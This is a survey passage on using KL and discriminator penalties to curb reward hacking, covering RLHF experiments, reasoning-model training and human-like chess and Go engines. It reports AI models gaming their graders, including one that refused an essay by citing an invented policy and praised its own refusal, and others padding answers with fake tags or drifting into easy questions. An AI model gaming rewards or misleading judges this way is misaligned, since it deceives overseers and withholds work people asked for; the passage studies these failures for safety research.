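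Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared penalties, can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Part of their counterexample has a good state and a bad state, and the agent can never leave the bad one, where the proxy reward is higher. If the reference policy moves from the good state to the bad one with a probability of 1% at each step, and the agent with a probability of 2%, the KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only about 0.004 nats per step. But if each step counts 1% less than the one before, the bad state's share of the weighted time spent in the two states is one half for the reference policy and two thirds for the agent. For any penalty weight, one can choose both probabilities small enough that the agent's gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty.

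For a language model that writes a single answer, a KL penalty on its actions is equivalent to one on its occupancy measure, because its state is the text so far, which records every choice it has made. The equivalence generally fails once the model uses tools or talks with people, because the responses it gets also determine which states it reaches.

Penalties on actions can also become extremely large when the reference is a network trained on demonstrations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that predict a bell curve of possible actions in each state. The curve should be wide in states far from any demonstration, where there is little evidence of what the demonstrator would do, but it became extremely narrow. The KL divergence between two bell curves includes the squared distance between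 their centers, divided by twice the reference's variance. If the centers are 0.1 apart, this term is 0.5 nats when the reference's standard deviation is 0.1, but 5,000 nats when it is 0.001.

The penalty then pulls the agent hard toward little more than a guess. In simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks, this made learning slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed the problem with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. A discriminator that compares occupancy measures avoids the problem differently, because it only has to detect that the demonstrator doesn't visit an unfamiliar state, not predict what the demonstrator would do there.

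### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Laidlaw and colleagues' agent maximizes one fixed proxy. Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against an adversary. The adversary considers every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and picks the one under which the current agent does worst. In the units of Theorem 5.1, the agent's gain under that reward is

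rG − √( (1 − r²)(χ² − G²) )

This is the exact worst case, so it is never lower than the limit in Theorem 5.1. But both expressions are positive only when G exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so the new formula guarantees improvement for the same policies as the old one. It does change how those policies rank, and so which of them training favors.

Across the five settings, the new agents did better under worst-case rewards than those from the original method and stayed competitive under the true reward. Liu and colleagues also chose r by worst-case performance, which designers can calculate without knowing the true reward. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and following distance. It shows which features an agent is most likely to exploit, but it loses some of its advantage when the true reward depends on a feature the designers left out.

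Part of the improvement came from a better discriminator. Liu and colleagues found that the original one received too few updates in each round to estimate the density ratio well, so the agent still visited states that the reference never did. More discriminator training reduced these visits substantially, even with the original objective. But their upper bound on the discriminator's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

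In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator found no behavior outside the reference's range for any of the policies. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the policies had no such behavior or the discriminator missed it. Their worst-case scores also leave out runs that reach situations the reference never visits, because an adversary could make the reward there arbitrarily bad. They report the frequency of these visits separately, so readers have to consider both figures.

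### Accompanying live musicians

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* that adversarial methods have mostly fallen out of favor since large language models arrived, with a few recent exceptions for narrow tasks such as detecting fake news. Their experiment is closer to a true human-likeness penalty than the simulator tests are, because the discriminator learns from music that people composed.

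Wu and colleagues' system plays chords to accompany a melody, without knowing which notes come next. It starts as a network trained to imitate pop and folk songs. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for chords that other networks rate as fitting the melody. Without a discriminator, the system learns to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. They call this reward hacking, because the chords score well but make dull music.

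They therefore trained a discriminator alongside the policy to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in the songs, and added GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), to the other rewards. The results on test melodies are below, where harmony is the share of the time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity estimates the number of distinct patterns in the output.

| System | Harmony | Diversity |
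|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Human-composed chords | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator closed 82% of the diversity gap between the hacked system and human composers, and harmony improved slightly. On a collection of songs that the system hadn't trained on, diversity rose from 8.0 to 11.3, compared with 11.0 for the human-composed chords. Rewarding human-likeness didn't reduce performance on the main task here, probably because good accompaniment is something people do.

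Both versions in the table that were trained by reinforcement learning also had a KL penalty for diverging from a model that sees the whole melody in advance. The penalty didn't prevent the repetition, but its weight was only 0.001, so this doesn't rule out that a stronger one would have worked.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three anonymous systems. They gave the one with the discriminator the highest average ratings for how well it matched their playing, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. Its lead over an earlier system trained without a discriminator was statistically significant for adaptation and control. One musician complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". But that system had also trained on fewer songs and lacked a bonus for varied output, so the discriminator may not account for the whole difference in ratings.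 By contrast, the two versions in the table that were trained by reinforcement learning differ only in the discriminator.

The discriminator didn't stop every hack. The reward also included simple rule-based penalties for faults such as repeating a chord too often or producing an invalid sequence. When Wu and colleagues removed these penalties, the policy began to produce invalid sequences that still scored well on the remaining rewards. No song in the data contains such sequences, so an ideal discriminator would have detected them. Either this discriminator missed them, or it detected them but the loss of its reward, which can't fall below zero, was too small to outweigh the other rewards.

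### Hacking a human-likeness reward

The music system combined the discriminator with a reward for fitting the melody. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made human-likeness a goal in itself, training a companion chatbot with a reward of 1 when a judge model classified its reply as human and 0 otherwise.

The first judges were general-purpose language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified between 42% and 51% of sentences as human-written or machine-written, about the accuracy expected from random guessing if the two kinds were equally common. When the team used such a judge in training, the chatbot's reward kept rising while its replies became stranger.

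The team then trained two judges of its own on messages by human annotators and by language models. One saw only the reply, and the other also saw the conversation before it. The team tested both on ordinary examples and on a set of hard ones that included the strange replies from the failed training:

| Judge | Ordinary examples | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
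| Also sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The first judge led to severe reward hacking in training, despite its better figures. The chatbot learned to write replies that sounded natural but made little sense in the conversation. The second judge produced a better balance between natural wording and coherence, so the team used it for the final model. A judge's accuracy on existing text, even text from earlier hacks, was a poor predictor of how well it resisted reward hacking in training.

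The team trained its judges in advance, whereas GAIL keeps retraining the discriminator on the policy's latest behavior. Retraining would probably have caught some of the strange replies. It couldn't have caught replies that were odd only in context, because a judge that never sees the conversation has no way to detect the difference. The final gain was also modest. On a benchmark's human-likeness scale, the original model scored 2.85, fine-tuning on example conversations raised this to 3.08, and reinforcement learning raised it to 3.12. (A later section covers language models that learn to evade text detectors, which face a similar kind of judge.)

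### How strong the discriminator should be

A weak discriminator allows some hacks, but one that is too strong can stop the policy from learning. If the discriminator classifies everything the policy produces as artificial with near certainty, D and the reward are both close to zero for every attempt, so the policy gets almost no indication of which attempts were better.

Wu and colleagues dealt with this by updating the discriminator less often than the policy. For the first 200 steps, they updated it once for every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when its recent reward to the policy averaged more than 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. The policy therefore had to fool the current discriminator fairly well before the discriminator was trained further. In total, they updated the policy 1,000 times and the discriminator 67 times. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's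 reward lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 without increasing diversity.

Liu and colleagues drew the opposite lesson and trained their discriminator more. The form of the reward may partly explain the difference. Suppose a strong discriminator gives one attempt a D of 0.001 and a slightly better attempt a D of 0.002. Under GAIL's formula, their rewards differ by only 0.001. Under a KL penalty, which uses the logarithm of the density ratio, they differ by 0.69, so the policy still gets a usable signal about which attempt was better. The chi-squared penalty makes the difference larger still, but it also causes the numerical problems that made Laidlaw and colleagues clip it.

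Giving the discriminator more information doesn't always make it more useful. When Wu and colleagues gave theirs the melody as well as the chords, diversity fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony fell to 0.467. They suspect that the extra information made it easier to memorize particular songs from the training data. The chatbot's judge needed the conversation as input, but the music system already had a separate reward for chords that fit the melody.

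## Experiments with KL penalties in language models

To apply a KL penalty, the training program has the reference process each answer that the model in training writes, and compares the probabilities that the two assign to each token. In the form that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the penalty for one token is approximately

λ × ( ln π(token) − ln h(token) )

where π is the model in training, h is the reference, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far. The reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the answer, but every token carries its own penalty.

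Many recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. The version of GRPO in *ShorterBetter* (2025) estimates the divergence at each token as r − ln r − 1, where r is h(token)/π(token). In an invented example, the reference gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the model in training gives each 0.5:

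| Token | Reference | Model in training | Log difference | GRPO estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.59 | 0.21 |
| Average over the model's choices | | | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Both formulas average to the KL divergence, 0.51 nats, but the GRPO estimate is never negative.

The reference model is at best a stand-in for human writing. Some developers fine-tune it on answers that people wrote. Others start from an instruction-tuned model, already trained to please raters, or from a model that learned to reason by copying another AI system. Base models read as more human than instruction-tuned ones, as a later section explains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the penalty is meant to keep the model near text on which the reward model was trained and where the quality of the language is known to be reasonable, and does not mention human behavior.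 The experiments below therefore test whether staying near the reference model prevents reward hacking, and they give only indirect evidence about staying near human behavior.

### How the true score peaks and falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and then optimized a language model against the proxies. The language model had already been fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations.

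As the model moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β ln d)

Best-of-n means sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

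"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the gap between the proxy and gold scores was wider with it. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as early stopping would. The paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

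If the penalty only determines where on the curve training ends, designers need to know where the peak is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the amount of preference data. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the gain over the reference is then at most

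σ √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the chance that any given response is a possible answer to the prompt. The two terms have a simple explanation. Spending K nats is roughly like choosing the best of e^K samples, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. But M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so the data can't identify anything better than the best of those that suit the prompt. If pM is 1,000, a budget above 7.6 nats adds nothing to the limit, and each further nat of useful budget takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

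Aouad and colleagues tested this with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, the predicted growth explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, growth with ln M fitted almost as well as growth with its square root. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so it is uncertain whether the rule holds for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

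### Training against an AI judge

Many developers now use a language model as a judge to grade answers during training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a KL penalty stops the model being trained from exploiting such a judge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to predict the grades, from 0 to 9, that a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against the Qwen judge with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard.

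The gold-standard judge's grades showed similar reward hacking at every penalty weight. The effect on the training judge's grades is less clear. The paper's text reports high training rewards at weights larger than 0.01, which is odd because a heavier penalty should make high rewards harder to reach. "Larger" may be a slip for "smaller". If so, the result is stronger evidence against the penalty, because the heavier weights limited the training reward without protecting the gold score. A weight above 0.1 might still have prevented the hacking, since a heavy enough penalty keeps any model close to its reference model.

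The gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b, can be hacked too. Liu and colleagues also trained Llama, without a KL penalty, against a judge that reasoned before grading, and gpt-oss-120b's grades rose to very high levels. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the model refused, cited an invented platform policy against writing essays, added a marker suggesting the response had ended, and then praised its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected. The same model beat the baseline in about 90% of comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

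A person asked for a short essay would not answer like this, so even a crude comparison with human answers should expose the trick. The trick also shows that a gold score is still a proxy, though a better one. A preserved gold score is good evidence for a penalty only if the gold-standard judge hasn't been fooled.

### A case where the penalty worked

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) used tasks where a judge's mistakes are easy to detect. They trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In some runs a fixed rule checked the final answer, and in others a small language model that was given the correct answer graded the work from 1 to 5. The table shows the true accuracy on test problems. The last row is for their own method,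 which the next subsection explains.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, training against the judge almost completely destroyed the larger model's ability to solve the problems. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage. But where the rule made the reward hard to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

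The penalty also helped on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, where the reward came from a learned reward model. At three model sizes, it raised the share of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer from 12.8% to 16.9%, from 21.7% to 27.6%, and from 44.2% to 52.8%. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early based on its win rate in training, so the penalty improved on early stopping alone. This differs from the result of Gao and colleagues, who had warned that it might depend on the settings.

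One likely reason the penalty worked here but failed against the Qwen3-14B judge is the kind of hack. A reference model would rarely fill a math answer with brackets and made-up tags, so each of those tokens incurs a large penalty. Hacks made of ordinary-looking sentences incur a much smaller penalty. The reference model here also already solves 37.5% of the problems, so it is a fairly good model to stay close to.

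### Penalizing steep gradients instead

Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer, such as strange formatting, raises the proxy reward a lot but hardly changes the true quality. Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, the vector that shows how the average reward changes with each of the model's parameters. Training then favors flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely change the reward.

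Ackermann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a flat maximum makes sharp differences in reward between similar answers less likely, and that such differences imply errors in the reward model. The proof requires continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually, and neither assumption fits text well. The experiments support the method better than the proof does. The gradient grew as hacking began, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in all four columns of the table and at all three sizes on AlpacaFarm. But the method can't detect a proxy that is wrong over a broad, flat region, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favor one.

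Gradient regularization has no reference model, so it doesn't favor human-like text. Its success suggests that some of the protection a KL penalty provides has little to do with resemblance to the reference. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varies the penalty weight on a small model, Pythia 1B, and makes the related point that a KL penalty controls how far the model moves but discourages all directions equally, including those in which the reward model is reliable.

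A second experiment by Ackermann and colleagues kept the KL penalty but periodically replaced the reference with the current model. With a penalty weight of λ, each round multiplies the reference probabilities by e^(reward/λ), so the best policy after i rounds is the same as after a single round with a weight of λ/i. The resets did better than any fixed weight they tried. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, they raised Pythia 1B's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. However, the penalty no longer limits how far the model can move in total from the original reference, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human summaries, and this defeats its purpose for a designer who wants it to keep an agent human-like.

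### Faults the reference passes on

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps the relative probabilities that two equally rewarded answers had in the reference model. This matters when a program checks the answers, because the program may give full reward both to correct answers and to ones that exploit a gap in the check.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting where training without a strong KL penalty made exploits rarer than they were among the base model's accepted answers. Raising the penalty weight to 0.3 brought back the base model's mix of accepted answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The paper concludes that a KL penalty "is not a free defense", because it helps only if the base model's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

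A policy trained with a KL penalty also inherits bad answers from the reference, even when the reward model scores them low. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that if the reference sometimes produces a bad output, the best policy under the penalty does too, because multiplying a positive probability by e^(reward/λ) never gives zero. Any policy that produces fewer bad outputs than this one must score lower on the penalized objective.

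Suppose the reference gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times, and that the harmful answer's reward is 10 points lower than every other answer's. At λ = 2, a weight that Zhao and colleagues used in one experiment, the best policy still gives the harmful answer about 7 times in a million, or roughly 7,000 times in a billion requests.

But the incentive to keep such answers is very weak. In this example, a model that never gave the harmful answer but otherwise behaved the same would score only about 0.00001 points lower on the penalized objective. The bigger obstacle to removing them is that reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability only of outputs the model samples, and this one would appear about once in 150,000 answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second model to find low-reward outputs, then lower the probability of those outputs in the main model. With small models,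 this produced fewer bad outputs than ordinary reinforcement learning for the same average score.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers, and many have dropped the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite the open model families GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and say Kimi kept the penalty for stability. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists six other projects that trained without it, including DAPO, MiMo and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Two other projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept it and still reported substantial improvements.

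One reason for dropping the KL penalty is that a rule-based reward is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to stay where the reward model is reliable. Developers also want the model to change a lot, and according to the survey, Open-Reasoner-Zero's tests suggested that the penalty significantly restricts growth in response length. The penalty also adds computation, because the reference model has to process every sampled answer. *iGRPO* (2026) compared several small penalty weights and chose zero to reduce this overhead.

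The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct test of the KL penalty. The reference model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had learned from the output of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. After a first stage of training with a penalty weight of 0.001, the Skywork team continued with either the same weight or no penalty. With the penalty, the model's KL divergence from the reference fell quickly toward zero, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, improved little after that. The team trained the models it released without a KL penalty at any stage.

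A weight of 0.001 was too high for Skywork, but a weight of 0.1 did not stop hacking in the judge experiment, so the weight alone is a poor guide to how strongly a penalty constrains a model. In GRPO, if the sampled answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, none is above average, and the reward provides no learning signal. Only the penalty then acts, pulling the model back toward the reference. Such ties are less common when a judge gives finer grades.

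Other tests found smaller or mixed effects. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the penalty made no noticeable difference to training. In *APO* (2025), a model that handles both images and text did worse on reasoning problems when trained with a penalty, but consistently better on general benchmarks. Measuring only the trained skill can therefore hide what a model loses without the penalty.

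Even a rule-based reward can lead to some unwanted behavior. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on harder math problems without a KL penalty, accuracy on the most difficult group rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. With gradient regularization, it reached 16.2%. They interpret the decline as the model concentrating on easy questions, where reward is easier to earn. The failure is mild compared with the collapse under the AI judge, which helps explain why developers have been willing to train without the penalty.

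### Whether people can still read the reasoning

A KL penalty applies to every token, so it limits how the model words the steps before its final answer, whereas a rule that checks only the answer does not. Removing the penalty allows that wording to drift, although something else in training has to cause the drift.

In a toy experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens and earned reward for not being toxic. Without a KL penalty, it learned to write phrases like "member member" and "contributor contributor". With a very heavy penalty, it wrote "good man", "world leader" and "college professor". The toxicity classifier happened to reward the repetition, and without the penalty, nothing in training favored normal English.

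Drift can also spread to text that isn't directly rewarded. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for counseling and creative writing. Patterns that the reward model favored spread to most responses and to the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. To counter this, they had a language model read samples during training and write new penalties for the unwanted patterns it found. This suppressed the patterns, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect a KL penalty would have had.

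Neither experiment measured whether people could still follow a chain of reasoning, and the tests of KL penalties in reasoning models mostly compared accuracy, reward and divergence. There is therefore only weak evidence that dropping the penalty makes reasoning unreadable, though the mechanism is plausible. Readability matters for safety because many tests, including the evaluation-awareness tests described earlier, rely on reading what a model writes before it acts.

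Keeping the penalty wouldn't guarantee readable reasoning either. KL divergence adds up across tokens, so even with a small amount per token, a long chain of reasoning can include whole passages that the reference model would almost never write. If the reference is itself a reasoning model, as in Skywork's test, staying close to it preserves that model's habits, whether or not people find them easy to read. A more direct test would be to train the same model with and without the penalty, then ask people to predict each version's next action from its reasoning.

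## Human-like play in chess, Go and Diplomacy

Board games allow cleaner measurements than the language model experiments did, because websites have recorded billions of human moves along with each player's skill, and the result of each game is clear.

Games can therefore show how much ability a program loses by playing like a human. They show much less about how human-likeness benefits safety, because winning is exactly what a chess program's designers want. This leaves an optimizer no gap between proxy and goal to exploit, unlike in the traffic simulation. A safety experiment would need a flawed score, such as the number of pieces captured, and the studies below didn't use one.

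### Measuring strength and resemblance

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating that predicts results. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game, a player who did better than expected gains points, and one who did worse loses them. Most of the chess data comes from Lichess, a free website that uses a descendant of Elo's system. The average rating there was 1525 in 2020, according to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, and a tenth of players were above 2000.

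Researchers usually measure how closely a model resembles human players by its move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the model's first choice is the move the human played. They normally leave out the opening moves, which many players have memorized, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg first tested whether weakening a strong chess program makes it play more like a human. They used Stockfish, a leading engine that searches through possible continuations. Websites make it beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. Versions with limits from 1 to 15 moves chose the same move as the human 33% to 41% of the time. The version that searched deepest matched human moves best, even those of weak players it would easily beat, so limiting the search made Stockfish weaker without making it play more like a weak human.

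### Training on human games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg introduced Maia, a chess engine whose neural network design comes from AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned to find winning moves by playing against itself, while Maia learned to predict the next move in human games. The team trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Maia plays the network's top prediction without searching ahead.

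Maia's nine versions reached peak accuracies of about 51% to 53%, and each did best on players near its own rating band. The best version of Leela, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, reached 46%. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. No model could predict blunders this often if weak players simply mixed good moves with random ones.

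Later models replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Maia-2* (2024) took this approach, as did Allie, a model that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained on 91 million games. Allie reads a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model reads text. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, introduced in May 2026, represents each of the 64 squares separately and also sees the previous seven positions. On the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games, the accuracies were:

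| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version nearest each player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-3 achieved this with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. According to Maia Chess, the project's website, the current engine can target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600.

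Monroe and colleagues used the same network design to make Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, and concluded that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". But they trained one network to predict people and another to win. Their result shows that a single design suits both purposes, but not that one agent can play like a person and like Leela at the same time.

### What 57% means

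An accuracy of 57% can be consistent with human-like play, because people choose different moves in the same position. Suppose that in some position 60% of players choose one move, 30% a second and 10% a third. A model that predicts a single move there can be right at most 60% of the time. Two players picked at random from the same group would choose the same move with a probability of only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%.

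A perfect imitation of these players would therefore score 46%, while a program that always plays the most popular move would score 60%. Yet the second program is easier to detect. Its total variation distance from the players is 0.4, so the best discriminator identifies it 70% of the time from one move, and a longer record would soon show that it never plays the second most popular move. Move-matching accuracy measures how well a model predicts what people usually do, but whether its play resembles theirs also depends on how it turns those predictions into moves.

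Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach. As CSSLab points out, most positions occur only once, so researchers can't count how often people agree in them, and the same person might choose differently on a second try. But some of what looks like randomness in a population is personal style, which a model can learn. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) adapted Maia-2 to individual players using only 20 games from each, and accuracy rose from a baseline of 51.4% to 53.2%. A reference fitted to one person can therefore be narrower than one fitted to everyone at the same level.

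### Stronger and weaker than the people it copies

The weaker versions of Maia play better than the people they learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to facing a committee of 1100-rated players. Maia always plays the most popular move, so if 60% of these players find the right move in a position and the rest make various mistakes, Maia finds it every time. This averages out individual errors but not shared ones, so if 60% of players fall into a trap, Maia always falls into it.

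At higher ratings, the effect reverses. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found from Lichess ratings that the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 appears clearly weaker than those players, except in bullet chess, where each player has about a minute for the whole game. This suggests that the network is weaker because it doesn't calculate. Strong players work through possible continuations when they have time, while the network has to produce a move in a single pass.

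Allie gives a better measure of how much playing strength is lost by imitating people, because its training data included much stronger players. Zhang and colleagues had several programs play a total of 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The version of Allie without search adjusted its play to the opponent's rating and sampled moves from its predicted probabilities. It was about as strong as most of its opponents, but against players rated around 2500 it performed like a player rated 2136. By Elo's formula, a player rated 364 points below an opponent is expected to score about 11%.

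Choosing the most likely move every time didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Allie set to imitate a 2500-rated player, its performance against 2500-rated opponents rose only to 2260. Against 1100-rated opponents, it performed at 1799, far too strong, because this method averages out errors.

These figures measure how much playing strength is lost when a model imitates human players imperfectly. A perfect imitation of a 2500-rated player would be as strong as that player. An agent that uses a learned model as its reference may lose strength for two reasons, because it is held to a human level and because the model falls short of that level.

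### Searching without leaving human play

Jacob and colleagues recovered the lost strength by adding search while keeping it close to the imitation model. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a game by repeatedly simulating lines of play. At each position in a simulation, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × h(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here Q(a) is the average result the program predicts after move a, h(a) is the probability the imitation model assigns to that move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n(a) is the number of those that took move a. The second term is large for moves that people often play and shrinks as the program explores them. When the search ends, the program chooses each move with probability proportional to how often it explored that move.

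Earlier work had shown that this procedure approximately maximizes

expected result of π − λ × KL(h‖π)

For a fixed amount of search, λ is proportional to the constant c. When c is very large, the program reproduces the imitation model, and when c is near zero, it chooses the move it predicts will score best. Standard tree search with a human model therefore already applies a version of the human-likeness penalty.

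However, this KL divergence averages over the human's moves, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the agent's. The difference matters for moves that people hardly ever play. Suppose an agent plays one such move half the time and otherwise plays like a person. Averaged over the human's moves, the divergence is at most 0.69 nats, however rare the move is. Averaged over the agent's moves, it keeps growing as the move gets rarer and reaches 9.7 nats for a one-in-a-billion move. The penalty in tree search therefore mostly discourages an agent from abandoning human moves and does little to discourage it from adding strange ones. These experiments used only 50 simulations per move, so the program would rarely explore a one-in-a-billion move, and the small number of simulations probably provides much of the restraint.

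The table gives the accuracy at different values of c. Each chess model predicts players from its own training band, and the Go model predicts professionals.

| Model | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
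| Go | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

For Maia 1900, accuracy at predicting human moves rises from 53.2% to 54.3% as the search gives more weight to predicted results, then falls to 52.4%. Jacob and colleagues also played 1,000 games at each setting between the searching program and the plain model. Most settings improved both accuracy and strength, and at some the program won more than 90% of games while predicting people better than the plain model. By Elo's formula, a 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, although a lead over the plain model may not carry over fully to games against people.

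A little search makes the program both stronger and more human-like because people calculate too, and the imitation model lacks that calculation. Search helps most in imitating strong players, who presumably calculate more. Past the peak in human-likeness, the program relies on predicted results more than people do, so further search makes it less like them. The original Maia team found that search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, but they used a standard engine's settings, which were probably past the peak.

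On the rising part of the curve, the program moves away from its reference model and closer to actual people. A penalty based on distance from the model would count this as a departure from human behavior. Section four described the opposite error, in which an agent stays close to a model of people but far from actual people. Here the model is too weak in a known way, so holding the program closer to it would make its play both worse and less human.

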